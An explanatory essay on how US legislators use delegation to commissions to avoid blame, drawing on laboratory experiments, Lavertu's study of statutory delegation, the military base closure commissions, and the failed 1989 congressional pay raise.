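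Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. They found evidence that contracting out reduces blame, which the first study had not found, so it would be unwise to conclude that an internal unit protects politicians but a private firm does not. Which type of body takes the blame may depend on the country, or on what people there already think of contractors. Nowlan (2025), in *Judging the blame game*, examines how citizens react to blame shifting itself. A voter could accept that an agency caused a problem and still think less of a politician who keeps blaming the agency.

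How much delegation reduces blame may also depend on how much control the politician keeps. In *Discounting Accountability*, Stephanopoulos uses the example of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose head the president can dismiss at will. He asks whether voters would therefore punish the president more harshly for the agency's poor handling of a natural disaster than if the agency were independent.

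Ruder (2014), in *Institutional Design and the Attribution of Presidential Control*, compared news coverage of two agencies that enforce the same policy, one more insulated from the president than the other. Coverage of the less insulated agency contained more political material linking it to the president. When Ruder showed people this kind of material in an experiment, they attributed more control over the agency to the president.

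Thinking that someone is in control is probably a first step toward blaming them, though the two are distinct, so Ruder's results are in tension with Hill's. They could both be right if people blame a principal less for acting through a powerless agent, but only until reporters repeatedly remind them who is in charge. When legislators appoint a commission's members or can overrule it, reporters can point that out.

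### Do legislators delegate for this reason?

The students in Zurich delegated to escape punishment. In a version where receivers could not punish anyone, 66 percent of deciders chose the unfair split themselves and 17 percent delegated. When receivers could punish, only 17 percent chose the unfair split themselves and 56 percent delegated. Receivers knew the same amount about the deciders in both versions, and the student they could delegate to had no special skill, so expertise cannot explain the difference.

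Even in the laboratory, motives other than fear of punishment seem to affect whether people delegate. The 17 percent who delegated when nobody could punish them had nothing to gain by it, and they risked a fair split that would have lowered their payoff. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that some people want the money without having to think of themselves as greedy. In Oexl's experiment in Santa Barbara, by contrast, 13 of 40 deciders chose an unfair split themselves although delegating would have paid better. They don't seem to have done this out of ignorance. Oexl asked a few of the deciders what they expected, and the two who had chosen an unfair split themselves thought that delegating would have saved them $4.50 in punishment. She suspects that getting someone else to make an unfair choice for you can itself feel wrong.

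Elected legislators have more at stake than students and have been through a selection process that students have not. The survey experiments on traceability described earlier are some evidence that political elites care about being linked to a policy. *Strategic Delegation?*, an experiment with US state legislators, instead tests whether uncertainty about the next election makes them want to insulate a programme from politics, a prediction of the theory that legislators delegate to bind their successors.

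Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, studied 247 significant US laws enacted between 1947 and 1992. He used Epstein and O'Halloran's figures for the share of each law's provisions that delegated authority to the executive branch. These figures counted provisions that let officials change policy on their own, such as by issuing waivers or awarding grants under criteria the officials had set, but not requirements to report to Congress.

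Lavertu measured public attention to 19 issues with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the nation. The Policy Agendas Project, a research group, had sorted both the answers and the laws by topic. For each issue, he took the median of its yearly share of the answers from 1947 to 2004. He classed the eight issues with a median of zero, including agriculture, transportation and banking, as low-attention, and the other eleven, such as social welfare, civil rights and defence, as high-attention.

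In laws on low-attention issues, 36 percent of provisions delegated authority, compared with 25 percent in laws on high-attention issues. When Lavertu adjusted for divided government and how close the House vote was, the gap grew to just over 12 percentage points, which means the share of provisions that delegated authority was 48 percent higher in low-attention laws.

Congress delegated less on the subjects voters were watching. This counts against a simple theory of blame avoidance, in which legislators would delegate most on those subjects to escape angry voters. Delegation was also not detectably more common in laws that had passed the House narrowly, where taking a position was presumably riskier.

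The result is weaker evidence against the version of the theory in Fiorina's model and similar models, where delegation works because voters pay little attention. Public attention raises the total blame for an unpopular policy, but it probably also raises c, because attentive voters can more easily trace a loss to Congress. A legislator may then face more blame and be less able to escape it by delegating. Attention also makes credit more valuable, and a detailed statute lets members show attentive voters exactly what they delivered.

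Lavertu prefers an explanation based on organised interest groups, which he takes from the political scientist Terry Moe. Groups that expect the public to lose interest can accept a vague law and win the details later from an agency. If they expect the public to keep watching, they want the details fixed while they still have a deal. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation after the financial crisis. An industry lobbyist estimated that the law settled no more than 25 percent of the details. A consumer lobbyist worried that the remaining decisions would be made away from the public outrage that had helped pass the law.

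The pattern is also less consistent than the headline figure suggests. Only 7 percent of provisions in the 27 macroeconomic laws delegated authority. Without those laws, the average for high-attention issues would be about 29 percent, judging from Lavertu's averages for each issue. Environmental laws count as high-attention, yet 47 percent of their provisions delegated authority, more than on any low-attention issue except foreign trade. The relationship comes almost entirely from lasting differences between issues, so something other than attention could explain it. For example, space policy and energy may need more experts than civil rights does.

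Comparing laws on the same issue avoids much of this problem, and the evidence for blame avoidance is stronger here. Among high-attention issues other than defence and macroeconomics, laws delegated more if the issue had been unusually prominent in the three years before they passed. Lavertu's model predicts that when the share of the public naming the issue as the most important problem is 5 percentage points higher, the share of the law's provisions that delegate is about 6 percentage points higher. Laws that had passed the House by narrow margins accounted for this pattern. This is roughly what one would expect if members left difficult decisions to others when the public was paying attention and the House was closely divided.

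Lavertu mentions a more mundane possible explanation, that big laws attract attention and also tend to create new programmes and agencies, which count as delegation. But it is less clear why this would matter mainly when the vote is close. He concludes that legislative conflict can lead to vague laws, but only when the public pays enough attention.

He also found that laws on low-attention issues delegated more when public attention rose after they passed. He first suggests that blame avoidance might explain this, since members may have anticipated trouble, but later interprets the same result as a sign of interest group influence. The result was not statistically significant when he compared laws on the same issue, so it is probably weak evidence for either explanation.

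### Recorded votes and organised campaigns

None of these experiments tested how people who have just lost something react when an opponent attacks a legislator's recorded vote to create a commission. Receivers in the laboratory knew that the decider had delegated, and delegating still protected the decider, but nobody tried to persuade them that delegating was the same as choosing the unfair split. An organised campaign can make that argument and repeat it until election day, as legislators discovered over their own pay in 1989.

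The laboratory delegates also profited from the unfair split, which gave receivers a good reason to resent them. Commissioners usually gain nothing from closing a post office. Voters might therefore find a commission's decision easier to accept, or they might see the commissioners as doing a job Congress gave them and blame Congress instead.

The laws Lavertu studied mostly concern permanent parts of the executive branch, not temporary commissions. *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* is about commissions, but people can approve of giving a question to a commission and still be very angry about its answer.

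A more direct test would tell people about a painful local loss and vary whether their representative had voted for it openly or voted to let a binding commission decide. Half of each group would then see an advertisement attacking that vote. If the representative who voted for the commission still did better among people who saw the advertisement, the laboratory results would be a much better guide to contested elections.

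## How base closures let members oppose a list they could not stop

US military base closures are the best-known case in which Congress delegated a painful decision and the decision stuck. The largest bases employed tens of thousands of people, and when one closed, its neighbours knew the federal government was responsible. Even so, the Defense Department closed almost 100 major bases in the decade after Congress set up the first base-closure commission in 1988, having closed none in the decade before. These figures come from *The Limits of Delegation* (1999), an article by the political scientist Kenneth Mayer for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank.

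### Why no major base closed after 1977

Members of Congress had not always been able to save a base. In the 1960s the Defense Department chose which ones to close, and members from the affected districts protested at hearings without success. Twight (1989), in *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism*, cites a count of 954 closures and other cutbacks that the department announced between 1960 and 1969, all but two of which it carried out. Congress grew angrier with each announcement, especially one that named 95 bases two weeks after the 1964 election. After the department proposed another 274 closures and cutbacks in 1973 and 147 in 1976, Congress changed the rules for closing bases.

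Under the new law, which Congress passed in 1976 and made permanent in 1977, the department had to announce that a base was a candidate for closure and then complete an environmental review, which took at least a year. It then had to send Congress a detailed justification and wait another 60 days. The law did not prohibit closures, but a Pentagon official later called it "the functional equivalent of giving Congress a veto". Opponents had plenty of time to challenge the environmental review in court, hold hearings on the justification, or refuse the money needed to move a base's work elsewhere.

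In 1976 the Defense Department proposed to cut Loring Air Force Base in Maine by 83 percent. Maine's members of Congress helped start the push for the law restricting base closures, and they later threatened a special act to protect Loring. In the early 1980s they persuaded Congress to spend so much on new construction there that the Pentagon concluded it no longer made sense to close the base. Congress loosened the rules slightly in 1985, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each proposed one base for closure. When the Air Force named Mather, in California, Congress barred the department from spending any money to study closing it.

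Twight argues that the law made closures so easy to resist that not resisting became too risky politically. Before 1976, a representative who lost a base could say that the Pentagon had ignored her. Once Congress had taken the power to stop closures, voters could see other members saving their bases, so a member who lost one looked incompetent or indifferent and was easier to blame. Lawrence Korb, the assistant defense secretary, complained in 1985 that the system "basically compels" members to block closures their constituents oppose.

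Congress could have escaped this position by giving the power back to the Pentagon, but members did not trust it. When Congress asked Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger for budget cuts in 1986, he offered to close three bases, each in the district of a prominent Democrat, including the Speaker of the House. An earlier Speaker, Sam Rayburn, is said to have told new members not to seek bases because the department could use the bases as leverage over them.

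By the late 1980s, though, most members accepted that some bases had to close, provided, Mayer adds, that they were in someone else's district. Budget deficits were growing, and unneeded bases were taking up a growing share of a shrinking defence budget. Some of the bases were also hard to justify. The Army had founded Fort Douglas in Salt Lake City in 1862 to protect telegraph and stagecoach routes, and by the 1980s people knew it mainly for its comfortable surroundings and nearby ski resorts. Utah's members of Congress had still defeated the Carter administration's attempt to close it.

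### From the Pentagon's list to the vote in Congress

Representative Dick Armey, a Texas Republican, proposed in 1987 that an independent commission choose which bases to close, and Congress passed a version of his plan in October 1988. A second law, passed in 1990, governed the rounds of 1991, 1993 and 1995. Schwalbe describes how those three rounds worked in *An Exposé on Base Realignment and Closure Commissions*.

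The secretary of defense first proposed a list of bases to close or shrink, using eight published criteria and a plan for the future size of the armed forces. An independent commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, then reviewed the list. It held public hearings, visited bases, and could change the list where the department had departed substantially from its criteria. Congress's auditors also reviewed the work. The commission sent its final list to the president, who could approve all of it or send it back for reconsideration, but could not remove a base. If he approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days by a joint resolution of disapproval.

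The 1988 round gave the Pentagon more control over who sat on the commission. The secretary of defense appointed its 12 members, who drew up the list themselves, mostly in private. The secretary, not the president, then had to accept all of it or none. This first list named 86 bases for closure, and some members of Congress were furious about how the commission had chosen them. Representative Chris Smith of New Jersey complained that no commissioner or staff member had visited Fort Dix, an Army training base in his state. Others said the commission had hidden the information they needed to check its work.

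The 1990 law addressed many of these complaints. The 1991 commission held 29 public hearings, and at least one commissioner visited every base on its list. The commission also reversed the earlier decision on Fort Dix.

This openness probably improved the decisions, and it also let members be seen fighting for their bases. In June 1993 Representative Sonny Montgomery, chairman of the House Veterans' Affairs Committee, cleared his calendar to sit through hours of the commission's hearings on behalf of a naval air station in his hometown. Communities in southern California spent close to $1 million on lobbying the 1995 commission. At least $230,000 of that came from Long Beach and Los Angeles to defend a shipyard, which was closed anyway.

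### How the rules affected blame

A list took effect unless both houses of Congress passed a joint resolution rejecting it, and the president could veto that resolution. This made a list extremely difficult to stop. In 1995 the House defeated the resolution by 343 votes to 75. Opponents of the list needed 210 of the 418 votes cast to pass it, and President Clinton, who had already approved the list, would presumably have vetoed the resolution. Overriding him would have taken two-thirds of both houses. In the House that meant 279 votes, 204 more than the opponents had.

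Both houses had to pass a disapproval resolution to block a list, so when one house voted it down, the other did not have to vote. The House rejected the first such resolution in April 1989 by 381 votes to 43, and the Senate never had to take it up. In 1993 the Senate voted first, and the House never held a roll call on that year's list.

The default rule gave House members less cover in the other three rounds than one might expect, because their votes were recorded. Schwalbe's *A Statistical Analysis of the House of Representatives Vote on Base Closures* covers the votes from 1989, 1991 and 1995. A member who voted against disapproval was on record as letting the closures proceed, and an opponent could have used that vote in an advertisement. The rule mainly made each vote seem to matter little. If the commission had been only advisory, opponents could have accused each supporter of casting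 a vote that closed a base.

The package rule gave the unaffected majority a reason to leave the list alone, because rejecting it could lead to a new list with their own bases on it. *O Processo Decisório em Torno do Fechamento e do Realinhamento de Bases* (Lima 2012), a Brazilian doctoral thesis, counts the House members whose districts had a base closed or cut back with the loss of more than 300 civilian jobs. There were 27 of them in the first round and never more than 42 in any later one, out of 435. Representative Les Aspin said the first list had hit about two dozen members and left more than a hundred "breathing a sigh of relief", and those relieved members now wanted it to go through.

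The package rule also made it easier to refuse a colleague. A representative who wanted to save one base had to ask members to put every other base back in danger, and they could turn her down without seeming hostile to her district.

The timing of the announcements also helped members. Mayer notes that in three of the four rounds, closure announcements were scheduled for years without a congressional election. The exception was the 1988 round, whose commission had a deadline of December 31, several weeks after the election. House members therefore had more than a year in every round before they faced voters again, and in the first they could direct some of the anger at the outgoing Reagan administration. It isn't clear how much the delay helped, and Schwalbe doubts that a community forgets the loss of a base within a year or two.

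Finally, the procedure let members whose districts lost a base vote against the list in protest without any danger of defeating it. When the House debated the 1995 list, Representative Frank Tejeda of San Antonio, whose city was about to lose an enormous Air Force depot, said that he was probably engaged in "a fruitless protest" and compared his speech to a primal scream. His constituents could see that he was on their side, and the closure went ahead.

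Senator Phil Gramm of Texas had explained the appeal of this arrangement ten years earlier, while promoting a previous attempt at reform. He imagined begging the Pentagon to spare a Texas base and then lying down in front of the bulldozers until an aide dragged him away. The locals would say that he "got whipped, but it was like the Alamo", the lost battle that Texans remember with pride, and the government would save money. Twight describes the same effect under the 1988 law. A member could "truthfully blame the commission", and voters would judge her more by the position she took than by whether the base survived.

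But most House members whose district had a major base on the closure list did not cast a protest vote. According to Schwalbe, 37.5 percent of them voted to reject the list in 1989, 41.7 percent in 1991 and 38.1 percent in 1995. They were still much more likely to vote for rejection than their colleagues, of whom 9.1 percent did so in 1989 and 16.9 percent in 1995.

The percentages also imply that only about 8 of the 75 votes against the 1995 list came from members with a major base on it. Some of the other 67 members probably had losses that Schwalbe's data miss, since he left out smaller installations and bases that only shrank, and a base's workers may live in several districts. Others may have objected to how the administration handled the list. The protest vote seems to have been less essential than Gramm's story suggests, since a member who had already fought for a base at hearings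 and in the local newspapers may not have needed it.

### A collective dilemma or a way to shift blame?

Mayer explains the commission mainly as a solution to a collective dilemma in which nearly every member wanted fewer bases but none would give up their own. The Defense Department estimated that the four rounds would save about $6 billion a year after 2001. Divided equally among 435 districts, that is roughly $14 million each, which is very little to a district about to lose thousands of jobs.

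The commission avoided this problem because members voted for it in 1988, before anyone had seen a list or knew whose bases would close. They could agree that some bases should close, which most of them believed, and leave the commission to decide which ones. Mayer compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing how those rules will affect them.

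For this to work, Congress had to give up most of its power to revise the result. If members could reopen individual closures, he argues, they would again be responsible for them. Congress therefore exempted the commissions from the usual federal rule-making procedures and limited court challenges to their decisions.

Other writers focus on blame. In *The Base Realignment and Closure Commission*, a paper for the National War College, Goldfein (1994) argues that the design let politicians take part in the process while "absolving themselves of the blame for individual base closures". The unaffected majority could sustain the list, and the affected minority could go home and say, with a clear conscience, that they had done all they could. James Courter, a former congressman who chaired the commissions of 1991 and 1993, said of politicians that yielding to such a body "insulates them from the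 wrath of the voters".

Blame avoidance cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1977 law already protected members from blame better than a commission would. No major base closed between 1977 and 1988, so no member had to explain a loss. Legislators who cared only about blame would have kept that law. Congress gave it up because members wanted the savings, or at least no longer wanted to defend the waste, and Mayer's account explains this much better than blame avoidance does.

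His account also depends on members agreeing that some bases must close, which left only the question of which ones. Without that agreement, a commission would have been imposing losses that most members thought unnecessary, and they would have had good reason to vote its list down. He doubts that the model would work for broader questions, where such agreement is rare.

The 1988 law passed by 370 votes to 31 in the House and 82 to 7 in the Senate. Twight, writing shortly after the first list survived, suspected that it was popular partly because it left members ways to block closures later. In particular, Congress still had to approve money for carrying them out, so members could bargain over funds for particular bases as they always had. Her worry was reasonable at the time but turned out to be mostly wrong. After the first round, Congress appropriated the money in advance. Members thereby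 gave up much of their power to sabotage the closures, which suggests that they really wanted bases to close.

But the collective dilemma does not explain everything members did. If they had expected voters to accept the closures for the sake of the national budget, they would not have needed to make speeches about screaming or spend days in hearing rooms. They evidently thought voters would blame them, and they valued a procedure that let them oppose the closures publicly without stopping them.

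The two readings are compatible. The dilemma explains why Congress wanted a commission, and the wish to avoid blame helps explain why individual members could accept one.

### Whether members who lost a base lost votes

Members of Congress had long believed that losing a base meant losing the next election. Emrich (2020), in *The electoral effects of closing military bases*, examined every major closure under the commissions and found that the closures did not affect House incumbents' election results. Voters in these elections mostly punished the president's party and first-term members. The punishment of the president's party fits Arnold's cruder rule that unhappy voters simply punish the party in power.

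Lima reached a similar conclusion by comparing members before and after each round. Across the four rounds from 1988 to 1995, 129 affected members ran for re-election and 119 won. In 1990, 3.8 percent of the affected members who ran again lost, compared with 3.9 percent of House members nationally. In the 1992 general election, the figures were 10.7 and 10.8 percent.

The 1992 comparison leaves out four affected members who lost their party primaries that year. Lima attributes those defeats to scandals and redrawn districts. Bill Alexander of Arkansas, for example, had lost a base in the 1991 round, but he had also overdrawn his account at the House bank by $208,000 and faced a lawsuit over a large debt. Chester Atkins of Massachusetts, who had lost Fort Devens, was caught up in the same scandal and had a more competitive district. It seems doubtful that the bases decided these races, but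 leaving out all four members makes the result look tidier than it was.

The same problem arises with the political scientist David Sorenson's widely quoted claim that there is no evidence that a base closure has caused even one member of Congress to lose reelection. Schwalbe treats Alexander, Atkins and James Jontz of Indiana as exceptions because all three voted against the 1991 list and lost in 1992, but the closures may not have caused their defeats.

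Vote shares are more informative than defeats, because a member can lose a lot of support and still win. Among members who faced an opponent, the average share of those affected by the first round fell from 68.4 percent in 1988 to 62.3 percent in 1990, a drop of about 6 points. The national average, calculated the same way, fell by about 4 points, so the closures might account for roughly 2 points of the drop. Vote shares fell further for members whose districts lost more than a thousand civilian jobs than for other affected members. After the 1991 round, however, the average for affected members did not fall.

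None of the before-and-after changes Lima tested was statistically significant, but the 1990 test involved only about 20 affected members, so it could easily have missed a penalty of a few points. Such a penalty would hardly matter in a safe seat, and David Hadwiger's 1993 dissertation, which Schwalbe summarises, found that most of the bases chosen for closure were in districts where the incumbent's party had a strong advantage. A member with a narrow majority would have less reason to be reassured by Lima's results.

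It is also uncertain how much of this was due to the commission. Voters may have spared their representatives because the commission had made the decision, as Schwalbe suggests. They may also have been impressed by how hard their representatives had fought, or the closures may have hurt less than people feared. In 2001, nearly three-quarters of 62 communities that had lost a major base had unemployment below the national average. Comparing similar closures with and without a commission could separate these explanations, but there were no major closures in the decade before 1988. According to Lima, nobody had systematically tested the belief that closures make representatives lose votes, even for the earlier period, when the Pentagon made the decisions itself.

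Base closures can affect how people vote in other settings. Krumins and Zhukov (2026) studied the withdrawal of Soviet and Russian forces from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania after 1991. Communities that lost a base had higher turnout and gave more votes to pro-Russian parties, beyond the usual punishment of incumbents. Those voters could choose a party closely identified with the departing army. An American voter angry about a closure usually had no such choice, because the incumbent and the challenger would both say the base should have stayed open.

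### Kelly and McClellan

The commission protected members only while they could claim that nobody could have saved the base. In 1995 President Clinton made that claim harder to believe.

In June of that year the commission voted to close two Air Force maintenance depots that had not been on the Pentagon's list, at Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio and McClellan Air Force Base near Sacramento. The closures would eliminate about 12,000 civilian jobs at Kelly and 11,000 at McClellan, more than any other closures in the four rounds. Both parties expected to compete hard for Texas and California in the 1996 presidential election.

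The package rule applied equally to Clinton and Congress, so he could save the two depots only by rejecting the whole list. The White House hinted that he might. In early July, the Defense Department proposed hiring private companies to do the maintenance work at the same sites. The bases would officially close, but most of the jobs would stay. Clinton approved the list on July 13 and warned Congress not to interfere with the plan.

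He had found a gap in the procedure. The list settled which bases would close but left the administration some room to decide what happened to the work. The Air Force had done something similar at a smaller base in Ohio after the 1993 round, with far less trouble. This time the jobs were in two states that mattered to a president seeking re-election. Floyd Spence, chairman of the House committee responsible for the armed forces, said there was "no question" that presidential politics had been paramount.

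The House let the 1995 list stand anyway, although the 75 votes against it were the most any list had received. The damage showed in 1997, when members from districts near the three remaining Air Force depots tried to ban private contractors from doing the work of Kelly and McClellan at the old sites. They wanted that work for their own depots. A compromise allowed contractors to compete with the government depots. In April 1998 a leaked memo from the acting Air Force secretary mentioned strong White House interest in getting the defence company Lockheed Martin to bid and to do the work in California. Lockheed lost the competition, but Representative Norman Sisisky said that the memo had "absolutely destroyed any chance" of new closure rounds. In 1997, 1998 and 1999, Congress turned down the Pentagon's requests for more rounds.

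People had questioned the commissions' independence before. In 1993 the Air Force recommended closing McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, but the commission chose to keep it and close Plattsburgh Air Force Base in New York instead. Its chairman, Courter, had represented New Jersey in Congress. The statistical evidence of political favouritism in base closures is mixed. *Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures* (2015) reports evidence that presidents favoured some places for electoral and partisan reasons, while *The impact of political factors on military base closures* (Beaulier, Hall and Lynch, 2011) found no evidence of political influence on the 2005 closures.

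The president's intervention over Kelly and McClellan did more harm than these earlier suspicions because it was so public. Representatives who had told their voters that closures could not be stopped had to explain why he had helped San Antonio and Sacramento. Members who had accepted losses in earlier rounds could also feel cheated, since they had agreed not to interfere on the understanding that the president wouldn't either.

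Congress had other reasons besides the dispute to refuse further rounds. Mayer points out that the four commissions had already closed the most obviously useless bases, so any new list would hurt more. The federal budget was also moving into surplus, which made the savings less urgent. This fits his view that members had accepted the commission because they wanted what it could achieve. Another commission could presumably still have taken the blame for them, but fewer members thought that more bases had to close. Congress eventually authorised a fifth round, which recommended closing 24 more major bases, according to Roll Call's *Who Made Who*. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says that round, begun in 2005, was the last.

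## How the pay commission failed to hide a raise

The US Constitution requires members of Congress to set their own salaries by law, which has caused them political trouble for two centuries. In 1816, Daniel Webster and several colleagues lost their House seats after voting to replace a $6 daily allowance with a $1,500 annual salary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House ‘Rejects’ Pay Raise but May Pocket It Anyway*.

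Until 1967 Congress could raise its pay only by passing a bill. That year it created the Commission on Executive, Legislative, and Judicial Salaries, which was to review the pay of members, federal judges and senior officials every four years. According to Dwyer's *Congressional Pay* (1982), the commission advised the president, who could change its figures before sending them to Congress with the budget. The president's figures took effect after 30 days unless either house voted to reject them or Congress passed a law setting different rates.

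The commission only advised the president, who could ignore it. But the president's figures became binding if Congress did nothing, so members who wanted a raise no longer had to vote for one. Lists of base closures later became binding in much the same way.

Presidents sent Congress six proposals under this procedure, and three of them took effect.

| Year and president | Proposed pay for members | How Congress could stop it | Result |
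|---|---|---|---|
| 1969, Johnson | $30,000 to $42,500 | Either house votes to reject | Senate voted down a rejection; took effect |
| 1974, Nixon | $42,500 to $52,800 over three years | Either house votes to reject | Senate rejected it |
| 1977, Ford | $44,600 to $57,500 | Either house votes to reject | Neither house rejected it; took effect |
| 1981, Carter | 16.8 percent more than $60,662.50 | Roll-call votes within 60 days | Both houses opposed it |
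| 1987, Reagan | $77,400 to $89,500 | Both houses reject within 30 days | House voted a day late; took effect |
| 1989, Reagan | $89,500 to $135,000 | Both houses reject within 30 days | Both houses rejected it |

The original default was weak because a majority in one house could stop a raise for everyone, as the Senate did in March 1974. Timing may also have mattered. Nixon's proposal reached Congress in February of an election year, while the other five arrived in the first weeks after an election, though two of those also failed.

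In 1977 members of Congress received a 29 percent raise without voting for it. Within weeks Congress changed the law to require roll-call votes in both houses on any future proposal. The Senate rejected the next proposed raise for members, submitted by President Carter, by 93 votes to 0. Eight senators voted to let judges have the increase.

In December 1985, Congress went back to letting raises take effect by default. The Supreme Court had by then ruled, in *INS v. Chadha*, that one house could not overturn an executive decision by itself, so both houses now had to reject the president's figures within 30 days to block them. This made a raise harder to stop than in 1974. The proposals of 1981 and 1987 were about the same size, but only the 1987 one, which needed no recorded vote, survived. Two cases six years apart don't prove much, but members evidently believed that the rule made a difference.

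### A day late in 1987

A special commission proposed a salary of $135,000 in late 1986. Reagan cut this to $89,500 and sent it to Congress on January 5, 1987, so the 30 days ran out at midnight on February 3. On January 29, the Senate voted to reject the raise and attached the rejection to a bill that House leaders were determined to act on, which provided $50 million in emergency aid for homeless people.

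The House accepted the rejection on February 4, after the raise had already become law. It did so by voice vote, so voters had almost no way of finding out how their own representative had voted. Speaker Jim Wright told reporters that a rejection "voted today probably is as effective as one voted yesterday". William Ford, the chairman of the House committee in charge of federal pay, called the vote meaningless. The Senate passed a repeal the same day, with only a handful of senators present and little chance that the House would agree.

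Opponents of the raise argued in court that Congress had not officially received the proposal until it convened on January 6, so the House had voted on the thirtieth day, not the thirty-first (Dwyer, 2004, *Salaries of Members of Congress*). Two courts rejected the argument, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1988.

The result was close to ideal for House members who wanted to avoid blame. They could say they had opposed the raise, nobody could check, and each of them earned an extra $12,100 a year. But anyone could understand their trick once it was explained, and another pay commission was due to report the following year.

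### The defeat of 1989

In December 1988 the new commission, chaired by the lawyer Lloyd Cutler, again proposed $135,000, an increase of 51 percent. It also recommended that Congress abolish honoraria, the fees that members collected for speeches and articles, mostly from interest groups. House members could keep up to $26,850 of these fees a year and senators up to $35,800, so a House member who had been earning the maximum would have gained only $18,650. Common Cause, a group that campaigns for cleaner government, supported the raise, and so did both Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush. The raise would take effect on February 8 unless both houses rejected it first.

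The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported a Gallup poll in which 15 percent of Americans favoured the raise and 82 percent opposed it, even when it came with a ban on honoraria. Most people opposed the raise without having followed congressional salaries closely. Only 20 percent knew what members earned, and 56 percent could not name a figure at all.

Wright planned to hold no vote until February 9, the day after the raise was due to take effect. The House would then consider cutting the raise to 30 percent and banning honoraria. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rejects Pay Hike but It's Still Alive* reports that, of the House members who replied to Wright's confidential survey, 54 percent thought $135,000 "fair and proper" and 57 percent opposed holding a vote on it. Senator Christopher Dodd, one of the few who defended the raise openly, said the private feeling in some quarters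 was "vote 'no' and take the dough".

The Senate voted 95 to 5 against the raise on February 2. Senators would still get it as long as the House kept to Wright's plan, because one house could no longer stop a raise alone.

The plan failed because people outside Congress publicized it. Talk-radio hosts and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader attacked it, and letters of protest flooded congressional offices. Conservatives such as Representative William Dannemeyer argued that a Congress running large deficits had not earned more money. Most voters need help to trace a policy to their own representative, and this coalition provided that help every day. It had plenty of time to do so because the law gave eight weeks' notice of the raise.

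On February 6 House leaders moved to adjourn, which would have kept members away until after the deadline. Opponents forced a recorded vote on the motion, and it lost 88 to 238. The Los Angeles Times' *The House* listed local members' votes on adjournment beside their votes on the raise, and explained that a yes on adjournment meant support for letting the raise take effect without a vote. The next day the House rejected the raise 380 to 48 and the Senate rejected it 94 to 6, and Bush signed the rejection into law. About 11 percent of the House members who voted publicly supported the raise, although more than half of Wright's respondents had privately called the salary fair.

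According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pay Hike Killed in Decisive Votes*, some Democrats then blamed Wright for supporting the raise too weakly, and others blamed Nader and the news media. The commission had chosen the figure, but few people seem to have been angry with Cutler or his colleagues. Everyone could see that members of Congress would gain from the raise and the commissioners would not.

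### Why the same default failed here

In 1989, the rules for pay were very close to the rules for closing bases. Yet the House that rejected the pay raise in February let the first list of base closures stand ten weeks later, by an equally lopsided vote.

The base commission's list could survive a roll call because most members had no base on it. But every member stood to gain from the pay proposal, and voters in nearly every district opposed it, so any member who voted to let it through was taking a risk. The raise could survive only if the House did not vote, and the leaders' efforts to prevent a vote drew news coverage of their own.

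A protest vote was also more believable on base closures than on pay. Constituents had every reason to believe that a member who voted against a list with a local base on it meant it. A member who voted against her own raise, after making sure the vote would come too late to stop it, had to convince voters that she did not want the $45,500. According to supporters of the raise, many members who opposed it publicly hoped the House would let it through.

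There was a respectable case for letting outsiders set members' salaries. Fred Wertheimer, the president of Common Cause, said that when members vote on their own pay "it looks like you're feathering your own nest", whatever their intentions. But that conflict of interest could not explain Wright's timetable. A member who sincerely wanted an independent body to set salaries had no need to wait until the raise was secure and then vote to give some of it back. Voters could reasonably conclude from the delay that members wanted the raise and did not want to answer for it.

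The lack of a vote therefore angered people in its own right. Representative Craig James of Florida said that letting the raise through without one would have been "an ethical atrocity". George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, had endorsed the raise, but he thought people objected to the procedure as well as the amount. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pay Raise Plan Doomed by Leadership, Tactics*, the commission was supposed to shield members from resentment, but critics called it a device for avoiding accountability and used it to stir up more resentment.

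It is difficult to say how much of the anger was about procedure and how much was about money. The raise for all 535 members came to about $24 million a year, or roughly ten cents per American. The theories of delegation described earlier assume that voters ignore losses this small, so something other than the expense to themselves must have upset them. But the 16 percent raise of 1987 also took effect without a valid vote and survived, so the lack of a vote was not enough to defeat a raise of that size. The 51 percent figure probably drew people's attention, and the attempt to avoid a vote then gave opponents their best argument.

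### An open vote and a long freeze

After the defeat, John Palmer, a dean at Syracuse University, said he would have proposed smaller increases "through the front door". Congress did something similar before the end of the year. The Ethics Reform Act of 1989 restored two annual adjustments that Congress had blocked, which raised members' pay from $89,500 to $96,600 in February 1990. It then raised representatives' pay by another 25 percent from January 1991, after the next election. With that year's adjustment, they earned about $125,000, only $10,000 less than the figure that had caused the uproar. In exchange, they gave up honoraria. Senators excluded themselves from the 25 percent raise and took a separate raise of 22.8 percent later in 1991.

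The commission was based on the belief that members could never vote themselves a large raise, yet they did so nine months after the public had stopped one. The act answered some of the earlier complaints by tying the raise to an ethics reform and making members face voters before they collected most of it. The bill reached the House on November 15 and Congress finished with it on November 18, so opponents had days to organise against it instead of the weeks they had before.

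The same act replaced the old commission with a Citizens' Commission on Public Service and Compensation and ended the rule that let raises take effect without a vote. The president's figures would still be treated as a package, but they would now take effect only if both houses approved them unchanged by recorded vote, and only after an election. The new commission was due to meet in 1993, but Congress cancelled its funding that year and it has never met. Members had little reason to want it, since it would have made them vote publicly on figures someone else had chosen.

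A formula for automatic annual pay adjustments survived. Congress had first given itself such adjustments in 1975, and the 1989 act based them on private-sector wages. Each January members are due a raise equal to the growth in those wages minus half a percentage point, up to 5 percent. Nobody has to vote for the raise, but a 1994 law prevents members from getting a larger percentage than federal employees receive in basic pay.

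Members of Congress keep voting to block their own pay adjustments. The Congressional Research Service's *Salaries of Members of Congress* (2020) reports that Congress accepted 13 adjustments between 1991 and 2020 and denied 17, including every one after January 2009. Members have earned $174,000 a year since then. In 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson said inflation had reduced the value of that salary by 31 percent since 2009.

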